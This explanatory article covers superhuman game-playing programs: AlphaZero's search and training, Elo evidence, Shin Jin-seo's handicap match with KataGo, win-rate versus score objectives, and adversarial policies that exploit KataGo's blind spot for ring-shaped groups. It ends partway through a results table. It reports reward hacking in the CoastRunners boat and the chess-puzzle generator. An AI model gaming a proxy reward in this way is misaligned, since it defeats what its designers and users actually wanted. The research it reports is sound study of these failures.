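# Superhuman Game-Playing Programs: Winning the Game and Serving the People Who Play

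## What superhuman game programs do and whom they affect

A game-playing program is superhuman if it plays better than the best human players under stated conditions, such as time limits and handicap. The usual milestone in chess is 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In the board game Go, it is March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Designers mostly build these programs to maximise one fixed result, usually winning.

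When a superhuman program beats a person at Go, the score does not show whether the program served that person, harmed them or did neither. The loser may have wanted a hard lesson and got one, wanted a pleasant evening and had a miserable one, or met the program on a website and taken it for a human being. The moves could be identical in all these cases. Judging how the program affected the person requires knowing what it computes when it picks a move, what its victories are evidence of, and who has a stake in the game.

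### From a position to a move

AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single method, and many later programs follow its design. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In the example used here, the program is playing White in the middle of a game and has the next move.

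The program first turns the position into grids of numbers, one marking the black stones and another the white ones, and feeds them to a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula whose settings come from training. The network has two outputs. The first is the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. Here it might assign 50% to an attack on the left side, 10% to a quiet move on the right and small amounts to everything else. The second is v, an estimate of how good the position is, which comes from the part of the program called the value network. In AlphaZero, the value network shares most of its machinery with the policy. The estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In a game without draws, the probability of winning is (v + 1)/2, so a v of 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

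A program could simply play the move its policy rates highest. AlphaZero searches first, which means that it looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing. For every candidate move it stores the policy's probability P, the number of times n that the search has already tried the move, and the average value Q of the positions that followed. Each new pass of the search takes the move with the highest total of

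Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of passes made so far from this position and c is a constant that sets how much weight untried moves get. Say c is 1 and N is 100. The search has tried the attack 80 times, with an average value of 0.10, and the quiet move 10 times, with an average of 0.15. The attack scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. The quiet move scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10/11, or about 0.24, so the next pass explores the quiet move even though the policy rated it far lower. The pass runs on down the line until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated, gets a value for it, and carries that value back up to update the averages. When the time runs out, the program plays the move that the search has tried most often.

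On the way back up, the value changes sign at every step. Go is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a position worth 0.3 to White is worth −0.3 to Black.

The network's settings come from self-play: the program learns from games against copies of itself. It starts with random settings and plays. Each finished game yields a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to shrink the quantity

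(z − v)² − Σ π log p

for the positions in those games, along with a small penalty that keeps the settings from growing too large. The squared term falls as the value estimates come closer to the real results. In the sum, π is the share of search passes that went to each move and p is the probability that the policy gave it, so this term falls as the policy comes to anticipate the search. A better network makes for a better search, which supplies better targets for the network, and so on over millions of games.

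A program's objective is the quantity its designers built or trained it to maximise. In this procedure, the objective enters only through z. A win by half a point and a win by fifty points both count as +1, which is why AlphaGo often won by narrow margins. The formula does not include the opponent's learning, enjoyment or misery, so it would be wrong to read either goodwill or malice into the program.

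### How to tell that a program is superhuman

The common yardstick for strength in two-player games is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player rated A against an opponent rated B, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score, E, of 0.5. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score and the constant K sets how fast ratings respond to recent results.

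Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players move armies over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player sees only the cells next to their own territory and wins by capturing the opponent's base, called the general. The researchers trained a network with a policy and a value output for seven days on four graphics processors, using only self-play and no human games. The winner of a training game received +1 and the loser −1. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent plays directly from its policy, without search. The researchers then entered it on the game's public ladder for two months, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly standings.

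When the researchers recomputed every player's Elo rating from the 173,776 ranked games of that period, with K set to 10, the agent finished 154 points ahead of the next best player. Under the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.385)), or 0.71, so the agent should win about 71 of 100 games against that player. Each win would add 2.9 points to the agent's rating, and each loss would subtract 7.1.

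The direct records fall on either side of the prediction. Against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, the agent won 189 games and lost 67, or 74%. Against shimatetsu, the other of the two highest-rated humans, it won 32 and lost 18, or 64%. Straka and colleagues used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability that a player with an even chance in each game would do at least this well. That probability is 3.2% for 32 wins in 50 games and less than one in a hundred trillion for 189 in 256. The test treats the games as independent, but a person who keeps meeting the same unchanging opponent may learn something from one game to the next. That hardly matters for a result as extreme as the one against Mithraaaa. The shimatetsu result is weaker evidence, since the researchers' 95% lower bound on the agent's win rate there is 51%, barely better than even.

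The choice of K also matters because a larger K makes a rating depend on fewer and more recent games. With K at 10, the researchers estimated a 0.2% chance that some other regular player was rated at least as high as the agent. With K at 40, the chance was 11%. They call the agent "superhuman" based on the combination of the weekly standings, the recomputed ratings, the agent's results against opponents in every rating band, and the two head-to-head records.

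Human players still beat the agent in 192 of their 1,069 rated games against it. Its records apply only to one-on-one games with one move every half-second, which leaves a person very little time to think. A program with a high average can also have hidden weaknesses, such as the one Kellin Pelrine used to beat a strong Go program, as Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* recounts.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

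In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a free, open-source program by the American researcher David Wu. Shin won the match 2–1, but what the result meant depended on the conditions of play. According to 강 (2026), *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, in the Korean daily ETNews, Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points.

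The terms strongly favored Shin. They gave him two stones on the board before KataGo's first move and five hours of thinking time per game, plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds, according to an article published before the match by the Korean news site Insight (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 had played AlphaGo without a handicap, and together won one of eight games.

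羊城晚报 put the value of the two-stone head start at about 17 points. A Hong Kong account, now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, has Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with a win probability of 99%. But a percentage of this kind holds only if both sides go on to play about as well as the program does. Shin had lost the first game with the same two stones and won the second by only 4.5 points.

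Newspapers and websites nevertheless reported a victory of man over machine. The headline of 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) calls the win a "human triumph" over the AI "god" of Go. Neither that headline nor that of PC Gamer's English-language version, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, mentions the handicap, so a reader who stops at the headline will conclude that the best human is again stronger than the best program. Shin himself, in 이's report, called it impossible to beat today's programs on even terms. He expected to be the favourite with three stones and settled on two as worth a try. The Go school Go Magic, in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), likewise describes the handicap and the extra time as giving both sides a roughly equal chance.

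If the organisers did aim for equal chances, a 2–1 score is about what one would expect, whichever side won. By the test from the Generals.io study, a player with an even chance in each game wins at least two out of three exactly half the time. The match does give a rough measure of the gap. Shin with five hours and a two-stone handicap is somewhere near KataGo with 20 seconds a move. KataGo remains superhuman at Go on even terms by the definition used here, and three handicap games could not have shown otherwise.

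### Three questions about a winning program

Much confusion about these programs comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

Does the program win? Ratings, match scores and significance tests answer this, always for particular conditions.

A long run of victories doesn't settle whether a trained game program aims at winning, in the sense that its choices reliably bring about wins even in positions unlike those of its training. The designers wrote an objective, but training produced a network with millions of settings, and the victories are compatible with more than one account of what those settings do. Looking inside the network has helped only a little so far. Straka and colleagues examined one component of their agent that gives more weight to some parts of the board than to others. After the armies had met, and while the enemy general was still hidden, this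 component gave its greatest weight to the patch containing the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This suggests that the network keeps track of where the general is likely to be, though the researchers note that they have not shown that this tracking causes any of the agent's moves.

Judging whether a program's winning is good for anyone requires evidence of its effects on people's enjoyment, learning, fair treatment, standing or livelihood. Ratings don't measure these effects. The four records in the Generals.io study don't either, since they all concern game results, as one would expect in a study of playing strength.

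Whether a player wins and whether the opponent benefits are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A parent who deliberately loses to a child at draughts may do the child good. In Seoul, Shin could benefit from the event even while losing a zero-sum game to KataGo. Shin's contract, according to 이, paid 50 million won for each game, win or lose, and another 50 million for each win. When KataGo won the first game, Shin missed the bonus and lost some pride, but still earned 50 million won.

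### The people affected

The opponent is the most obvious person affected. Shin has played against programs for a long time. After losing to the Korean program HanDol in January 2019, Shin, then 18, told Aju News that players of the same generation would find it hard to win even if they worked at it. Seven years later, Shin was choosing the handicap. An opponent who knows the terms and agrees to them is in a different position from one whom a website pairs with a program. Mithraaaa played 256 games, which is a lot against an opponent that usually wins, but the ladder's matchmaker assigns its rated games, so the number is not evidence that Mithraaaa enjoyed them.

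A partner plays on the program's side and wins or loses with it. Generals.io has a mode for teams of two, in which a team loses only when opponents have captured both its generals. Straka and colleagues built that mode into their simulator but trained their agent only for one-on-one games. Its record is therefore no reason to expect it to be a good ally, especially for a person, since it played every training game against a copy of itself.

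People also use these programs to learn outside competition. According to 이, Korean professionals train most with KataGo, the program Shin played in July. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, wrote in Google's *8 years later* that students can learn far more by studying games that AI has played. Lee's view carries weight because he was a great player, but Google, which owns AlphaGo, published it on its blog, and it is a judgement about teaching rather than a measurement of what students learned.

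Superhuman programs affect even players who never face them. Lee also recalled that Go became even more popular in Korea after the 2016 match. KataGo computes the live graph of win probability that viewers of the Korean channel Baduk TV see during professional games. During the two-month trial on Generals.io, 14,616 people and programs used the ladder, and no human could finish a week in first place while the agent was there. A few leading players lost a little standing, but anyone can study the public replays of all the agent's games.

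Designers choose the objective and have their own interests in the result. Straka and colleagues treated victory over the best humans as evidence that a simple training method works in a complicated game. DeepMind's victory in 2016 brought it worldwide attention and a prize of one million dollars, which the company said it would give to charities, including UNICEF, and to Go organisations, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. A designer can also decline a match. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, visited Korea in April 2026, someone proposed a match between Shin and AlphaGo, but 이 says it fell through because Google objected.

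## How the objective of a game program is written

A finished game of Go has a winner and a margin, counted in points. A designer can build a program to maximise its chance of winning, its expected margin or some mixture of the two, and the best move in a position can depend on which objective the designer chose.

### Winning by half a point

Go players tend to judge their position by counting points, and they like a big lead because it leaves room for mistakes. AlphaGo compared moves by their estimated chance of winning. If a quiet move led to a half-point win 97% of the time and an ambitious one led to a twenty-point win 95% of the time, AlphaGo would play the quiet one. During the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, some of its moves looked slack to the professionals following the games, and others looked like plain mistakes.

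While the match was still going on, the AI-safety writer Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that Lee was probably far weaker than AlphaGo. A program that plays for the surest win, however narrow, can leave a board that looks balanced to people while the opponent's chances shrink with each small error. If so, the commentators who thought Lee was ahead until the game turned had misread the board. Good human players usually build a visible lead in territory, but nobody had written that into AlphaGo's objective, and it turned out not to be part of the best way to win. Yudkowsky also argued that if a professional thought one move best and AlphaGo played another, observers should conclude that the professional had misjudged the moves.

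Yudkowsky wrote the piece after the second game and posted it during the third. AlphaGo then lost the fourth, playing some strange moves, and he added a note at the top calling his argument "at least partially invalidated" by the loss. In an addendum, he suggested that the games might have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method rather than efficient play. He now guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its odd moves were too clever for people to follow and a few were simply bad. He expected stronger programs to settle the question within a few years.

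Later research partly settled the question by showing that AlphaGo-style programs do throw points away in the endgame, where people can count what each remaining move is worth. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, point to moves 210 and 214 of one AlphaGo game, and *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) reports the same behavior in Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor. Once a win is nearly certain, good and careless moves have about the same estimated chance of winning, so the program doesn't favor the ones that keep more points. This explanation is less dramatic than Yudkowsky's and covers only games that one side has almost won. It leaves open whether Lee was already losing when the board still looked even.

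AlphaZero did something similar in chess. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained it on a version of the game in which players may capture their own pieces. About 1% of its self-captures took its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning, because nothing in its objective rewarded a quick win. Someone studying these games to learn how to finish a won game would pick up bad habits.

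### Adding a value for points

Having a program maximise its margin can reward reckless play. Suppose one move is certain to win by 1 point, while another wins by 100 points one time in ten and loses by 5 points otherwise. The gamble has the higher average margin, 5.5 points against 1, but loses nine games out of ten. Morandin and colleagues also expected training on the score to be unstable, since a single point can change the winner. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* treats the choice between score and win rate as open, because people do play by estimating the score.

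Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gave KataGo a mixture. Its search maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin in points, positive for a win. The sign term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the other term, b is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized one), x₀ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins, and c sets how much points matter. Wu set c at 0.5 for the first two days of KataGo's 19-day training run and at 0.4 after that.

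The arctangent climbs steeply near zero and then flattens, and the factor 2/π keeps it between −1 and 1. With c set to 0.4, points can add or subtract at most 0.4. Every win is worth at least 0.6 and every loss at most −0.6, so a narrow loss is never worth more than a win. KataGo may still choose a move with a slightly higher risk of losing if the expected margin is larger.

A simplified formula shows where the choice changes. Move A wins 98% of the time, with an average margin of about 1 point, and move B wins 93% of the time, with an average margin of about 15. Give each move the value

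P(win) − P(loss) + c × (2/π) × arctan(margin/20)

and put the average margin straight into it. Move A gets 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for winning, plus 0.032c for its margin. Move B gets 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, plus 0.410c. The two are equal when 0.378c = 0.10, which makes c about 0.26. Below that value the program plays A, and above it B. With c at 0.4, B leads by 1.02 to 0.97. The program then loses 7 games in 100 instead of 2, and gains about 14 points on average.

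The 20 in this formula is illustrative. KataGo divides by the width of the board, measures the margin from its prediction x₀, and averages over its network's whole predicted range of scores. If the network had predicted an 8-point win before the move, and we again used the average margins in place of the whole range, the switch from A to B would happen at a c of about 0.22. Measuring from x₀ matters most in lopsided games. If the curve were centred on zero, a player 60 points ahead would gain only 0.03c from ten more points, because the curve is almost flat there. With the curve centred on 60, the same ten points add 0.31c.

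Wu added this term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, the format of Shin Jin-seo's match in July. A program that starts a handicap game with a 1% chance of winning has the same problem as one with a 99% chance, because almost all moves seem to leave it equally likely to win. Wu's experiments measured playing strength and the computation used in training, so they don't show whether people learn more from the resulting analysis.

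A program can learn to predict points without playing for them. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each part of the board. Wu estimated that without this, the network would need about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A designer could keep the predictions to speed up training and still have the search maximise only wins.

### Playing as if the game were close

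Morandin and colleagues dealt with the endgame problem by changing the question that the program answers. Their program, SAI, estimates its chance of winning for any number x of bonus points:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the lead the program predicts, after any compensation White gets for moving second, and β measures the program's confidence in that prediction. A negative x is a penalty, so ρ(−5) is the chance of still winning after giving up 5 points, which is the chance of winning by more than 5.

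Suppose SAI estimates that it will win by 10 points and β is 1. Its chance of winning is then 99.995%. A careless move that loses 2 points lowers this to 99.97%, a change the search can easily miss. SAI can instead evaluate its moves as if a penalty were subtracted from its score. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines the size of the penalty by specifying how far the chance of winning should move toward 50%. With λ at 0.5, the chance moves halfway, to 75%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 8.9 points. The careless move now lowers the chance to 29%, so the search will avoid it. SAI can also average its estimates over a range of penalties.

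With λ at 1, SAI treats every position as even and tries to win every point. When it is behind, the penalty becomes a bonus, which keeps it playing sensible moves against a weaker opponent who might still blunder. But any λ above zero distorts the program's estimate of its actual chances of winning, so it can risk a won game for a few more points, much as KataGo can with a high c.

SAI still learns from wins and losses alone. To teach it about different margins, the researchers restarted some training games midway, with compensation points that made the position roughly even. On the small 9-by-9 board, SAI beat a professional in an even game and a professional-level player after giving up 6 extra points. Human reviewers found that it wasted fewer moves than Leela Zero.

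*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) removes weights such as c. The designer only ranks the possible outcomes, for instance putting a 10-point win above a 5-point win, and the program aims for the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. The designer still has to decide what the ranking should contain, which depends on who will use the program. For example, a student going over a lost endgame needs the move that saves the most points, while a professional protecting a lead in a tournament needs the safest one.

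### The boat that never finished

AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, and it did. Its slack moves conflicted only with spectators' idea of good style. In other games, a program can score very well on its written objective and still fail to do what its designers wanted.

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. They earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress toward the finish. OpenAI trained a program to maximize the score because its researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than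 it could have by completing the course in the normal way.

The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designers wanted. It works well enough for people, who mostly start the game wanting to win the race and use the points to track how they are doing. The program's only objective was the score. A benchmark that recorded scores would have ranked it above the human players, although anyone who reached the finish line had raced better.

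DeepMind (2020) used the same boat to explain a danger of shaping rewards, which designers add along the way to a goal to make it easier to learn. Such a reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In its simplest form, a potential-based reward assigns every position a fixed value and gives the program the difference between the values of its new and old positions. The targets in the lagoon rewarded the boat again on every lap. With a potential-based reward, the boat would lose on one half of the circle whatever it gained on the other, so a full lap would give it no net reward.

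OpenAI suggested that a program could learn from demonstrations by people, most of whom would try to finish the race. It could also learn from people's feedback on its runs, or infer a sensible reward from many similar games. An inferred reward can also be wrong. If leaving the road brings only a small penalty in most racing games, a program might treat it as harmless in a setting where it is dangerous. A reward for finishing quickly would have kept the boat out of the lagoon, though designers whose programs race against people have also added penalties for unsporting driving. OpenAI's researchers were more concerned about fixed objectives in more serious uses than about the game, where the result was harmless and funny.

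### Testing new rules for chess

A program that only tries to win can also help people investigate what they might enjoy. Professional chess has many draws, and players prepare long opening sequences at home with engines, so some games end before either side has to think for itself. Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for small rule changes that would make the game livelier. Finding out how a new rule works used to take many players many years. Instead, they trained AlphaZero from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine altered versions. Each program then played itself 10,000 times at about one second per move and 1,000 times at about one minute per move.

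The table gives White's expected score in the slower games and summarises Kramnik's opinion of each version. Castling is a special move that takes the king to safety. Stalemate, normally a draw, occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

| Version | Rule change | White's score | Kramnik's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 50.8% | |
| No castling | Castling is illegal | 51.3% | Potentially exciting, with both kings exposed |
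| No castling (10) | No castling in the first 10 moves | 50.4% | Slower and less attractive |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 50.3% | Suits players who like slow strategy |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins | 51.1% | Minor effect |
| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 54.0% | Appealing to tactical players |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may also move two squares from the third rank | 50.9% | More dynamic and decisive |
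| Pawn-back | Pawns may step back one square | 50.1% | Repairs weak squares and allows bolder pawn moves |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 50.5% | Extremely complex, at times "alien" |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 50.8% | Entertaining, with new kinds of sacrifice |

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate=win had the fewest draws, but they also gave White the biggest advantage from moving first. The researchers also used the probabilities that AlphaZero's policy gave to each move to estimate how many plausible ways there were to play the first ten moves on each side. Ordinary chess had about 2.6 trillion, No castling about 1 trillion, and the slow Pawn one square version more than 80,000 trillion. A rule that reduces draws may therefore leave players with fewer good openings.

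Stalemate=win was among the four most decisive versions in AlphaZero's games, but Kramnik thought it would hardly make top-level chess more decisive, because a good defender can almost always defend without relying on stalemate. His view is plausible, since draws became more common in every version when AlphaZero had more time to calculate.

The method is weakest in generalizing from AlphaZero's games to human ones. Tomašev and colleagues assumed that what is hard for AlphaZero to calculate may also be hard for people, and they noted that only human play could confirm this. In the first No-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. This is encouraging, but we can't tell how much the rule change contributed without knowing how often the same players draw under the usual rules. Kramnik is also a single judge, and he had publicly championed No-castling chess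 before the study appeared.

### Rewarding a surprising puzzle

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) tried to include part of human taste in the objective. They trained a network on more than four million puzzles from the chess website Lichess until it could produce new positions. They then trained it further, using chess engines to calculate the reward. The reward was 1 for a position that passed two tests, 0 for a legal position that failed either test, and −2 for an illegal position.

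The uniqueness test required a single good solution. On a scale of winning chances from −1 to 1, the best move had to beat the second-best by at least 0.5. The other test was for counter-intuitive solutions, which a strong engine finds only after looking well ahead. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, write the score for this test as

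r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

where d is the search depth at which the engine Stockfish first finds the best move and v is the value of any piece that the move captures, with a queen worth 9. The score has to exceed 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes at a depth of 7, while one that takes a queen needs a depth of 13, presumably because people look at captures first.

The weights 0.8 and 0.1 reflect human judgement. The researchers collected 39 positions that players find surprising and 45 that they don't, and chose the weights that did best at ranking the surprising ones first. On 41 further positions, the score reached an average precision of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.38 for the uniqueness test alone. These samples are small for measuring something as varied as taste in chess.

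When the network was trained on the reward alone, its average reward rose almost to 1 because it was producing one qualifying puzzle over and over, and its output later broke down into mostly illegal positions. When Feng and colleagues added a stronger bonus for variety, the network produced boards crowded with pieces. When they rejected boards too similar to earlier ones, it changed irrelevant pieces and kept the same solution. In some runs, more than 30% of the puzzles contained pieces beyond those in a standard chess set, such as a third black knight. Withdrawing the reward for these puzzles cut the share to about 5%. Other positions were hard for the engine only because the losing side could give a series of pointless checks.

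The researchers added filters that compared solutions as well as boards, and a penalty for drifting too far from the network trained on Lichess puzzles. The share of positions that passed both tests then rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly more than the 2.1% among the Lichess puzzles.

Passing the tests is weak evidence that anyone will enjoy a puzzle. In a sample of about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the counter-intuitiveness score correlated at 0.34 with difficulty but only 0.02 with popularity. The researchers therefore asked eight strong players to rate 40 puzzles from 0 to 3. The average fun rating was 1.96 for puzzles selected by the reward, 1.49 for Lichess puzzles and 2.22 for puzzles from chess books. A booklet of generated puzzles averaged highest, at 2.56, but experienced players had helped choose its puzzles from the highest-scoring candidates.

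Three well-known chess writers, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, then reviewed the booklet. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three admired a puzzle in which White lets both active rooks be captured and then brings a badly placed queen back to the corner. They rarely agreed on other favourites. Avni wanted a puzzle to be challenging without being frustrating. Sadler lost interest when pieces stood in unnatural places or a complicated solution won very little. Levitt thought the endgame positions were not yet good enough to win prizes. The reviewers also found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and the collection less deep than traditional endgame studies. Their praise is not entirely independent of the method, because Feng and colleagues had drawn examples and themes from books by Avni and Levitt.

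Selkee and colleagues let players request a puzzle theme, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Their reward required the puzzle to match the request. Further training raised the share of positions with a single solution and the right theme from 22% to 42%, but among positions with a single solution, the share that counted as counter-intuitive fell from 0.93% to 0.36%. Another run raised that share to 2.23%, but only 16% of its positions had a single solution and the right theme, and training was kept short because the positions lost variety. A player who wants to practise forks would be better off with the generator that matches themes more often, even though it produces fewer counter-intuitive puzzles.

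## Telling what a program aims at from how capable it is

Go players usually rate a program by how often it wins. A program that rarely wins may be trying to win but playing badly, or it may be steering the game, perhaps with great skill, towards something other than a win.

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, Alex Mennen (2018) distinguishes what a Go program aims at from how well it plays. Mennen counts a program as aligned if its play is best modeled as an attempt to win, even if it loses to moderately skilled opponents. A designer could make a capable but poorly aligned program by adding a strong search to a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily. The search would find ways to reach whatever positions the network rated highly, such as a board with a stone in every corner.

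| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aims at winning** | A simple chess program that looks one move ahead and loses to club players | KataGo in an ordinary game of Go |
| **Aims at something else** | A network that likes filled corners, with hardly any search, so that it seldom gets them | The same network with a deep search, which fills the corners in almost every game and usually loses |

Three of these four programs have similarly low win rates. Giving them more computing time can help tell them apart. A weak program that aims at winning should win more often when it searches longer, while the one that aims at filled corners should fill more corners but win no more often. This check can mislead, because a program that mostly aims at winning may play worse after a longer search.

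### How search magnifies a mistaken value

Mennen notes that if the value network of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, mistakenly gives some losing positions high values, the search will look for ways to reach them.

Suppose a program can choose from three moves, A, B and C. Its network is right about A and B but badly wrong about C. The fourth column shows the network's estimates converted to the scale from −1 to +1 that the search uses.

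| Move | True chance of winning | Estimated chance | Value in the search | Policy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 35% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5% |

Suppose the program uses AlphaZero's search formula with the constant c set to 1, an untried move starts with an average of 0, and every evaluation of C returns the same mistaken value. The search spends its first 41 passes on A and B because the policy gives C so little weight. A program that stops after 40 passes therefore plays A and wins 60% of the time.

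The search tries C on the 42nd pass, finds a value of 0.80 and stays with it. After 100 passes it has tried C 59 times, A 31 times and B 10 times. The program plays C and wins 20% of the time. If its estimate for C had been correct, it would have kept playing A no matter how long it searched.

Overestimates do more damage than underestimates here. If the network had put A at 0.50 and rated the other two correctly, the program would have played B and given up only five percentage points. A search that compares hundreds of continuations and follows the highest value is especially likely to end up at an overvalued position. A longer search can correct the error if it reaches positions that the network correctly rates as lost. The average for C then falls and the program goes back to A.

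Training corrects such mistakes if they come up in the program's games. A true winning chance of 0.20 means an average result of −0.60. With v at 0.80, the squared error (z − v)² averages 2.60 over many games from that position. It falls to its minimum of 0.64 when v reaches −0.60. The search leads the program towards C, where it usually loses, and training on those losses lowers the estimate.

Mennen argues that search improves a program's aim as well as its ability. Training the policy to copy the search should weaken both slightly, since the copy is imperfect. AlphaGo Zero became very strong anyway, so the gains must have outweighed the losses. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), an essay about the same training method, adds that every game eventually has a winner, which keeps the program's estimates from losing all connection to actual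 results.

But those results come from games the program plays against itself. If both sides misjudge C in the same way, the side that should win may never find the winning reply. An estimate of 0.90 could then be nearly right for self-play but badly wrong against any other opponent.

### KataGo's blind spot

An adversarial policy is a program trained to beat one particular opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained several against KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not see the network's settings, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

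An early adversary exploited a technicality to win 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to end the game too soon, in a position that the computer scoring rules counted as a loss. After the researchers changed KataGo to prevent this, the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a deeper weakness. KataGo rates some large, ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture them.

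The researchers estimate that KataGo is far stronger than the best human players when it makes 4,096 search passes per move. The new adversary beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million passes, which take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

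The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, although it beats a program that beats professionals. People can also learn its method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin Jin-seo took a two-stone head start when he played KataGo in July 2026.

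David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered a simplified explanation in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Whether a group of stones survives depends largely on the empty points next to and inside it. Wu thinks the network may have learned something like walking along the group in every direction and adding up those points until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same points repeatedly. By Wu's estimate, this method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and ring-shaped groups often survive anyway, so training does little to replace it with a harder method.

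In Mennen's terms, a mistaken value is partly a failure of aim, since the search uses it to choose moves. KataGo's failure seems better described as a lack of ability. Its search was choosing moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and it lost less often with longer searches, which are more likely to reach the capture. A program that valued rings for their own sake would have built more of them as it searched longer.

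### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, Wu's team began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring under attack. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even with KataGo using only 32 search passes per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. After that, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 passes per move, still by capturing rings.

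Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from KataGo's own training and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which seemed a plausible reason for KataGo's trouble with large rings.

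The first three results in the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Network under attack | Search passes per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
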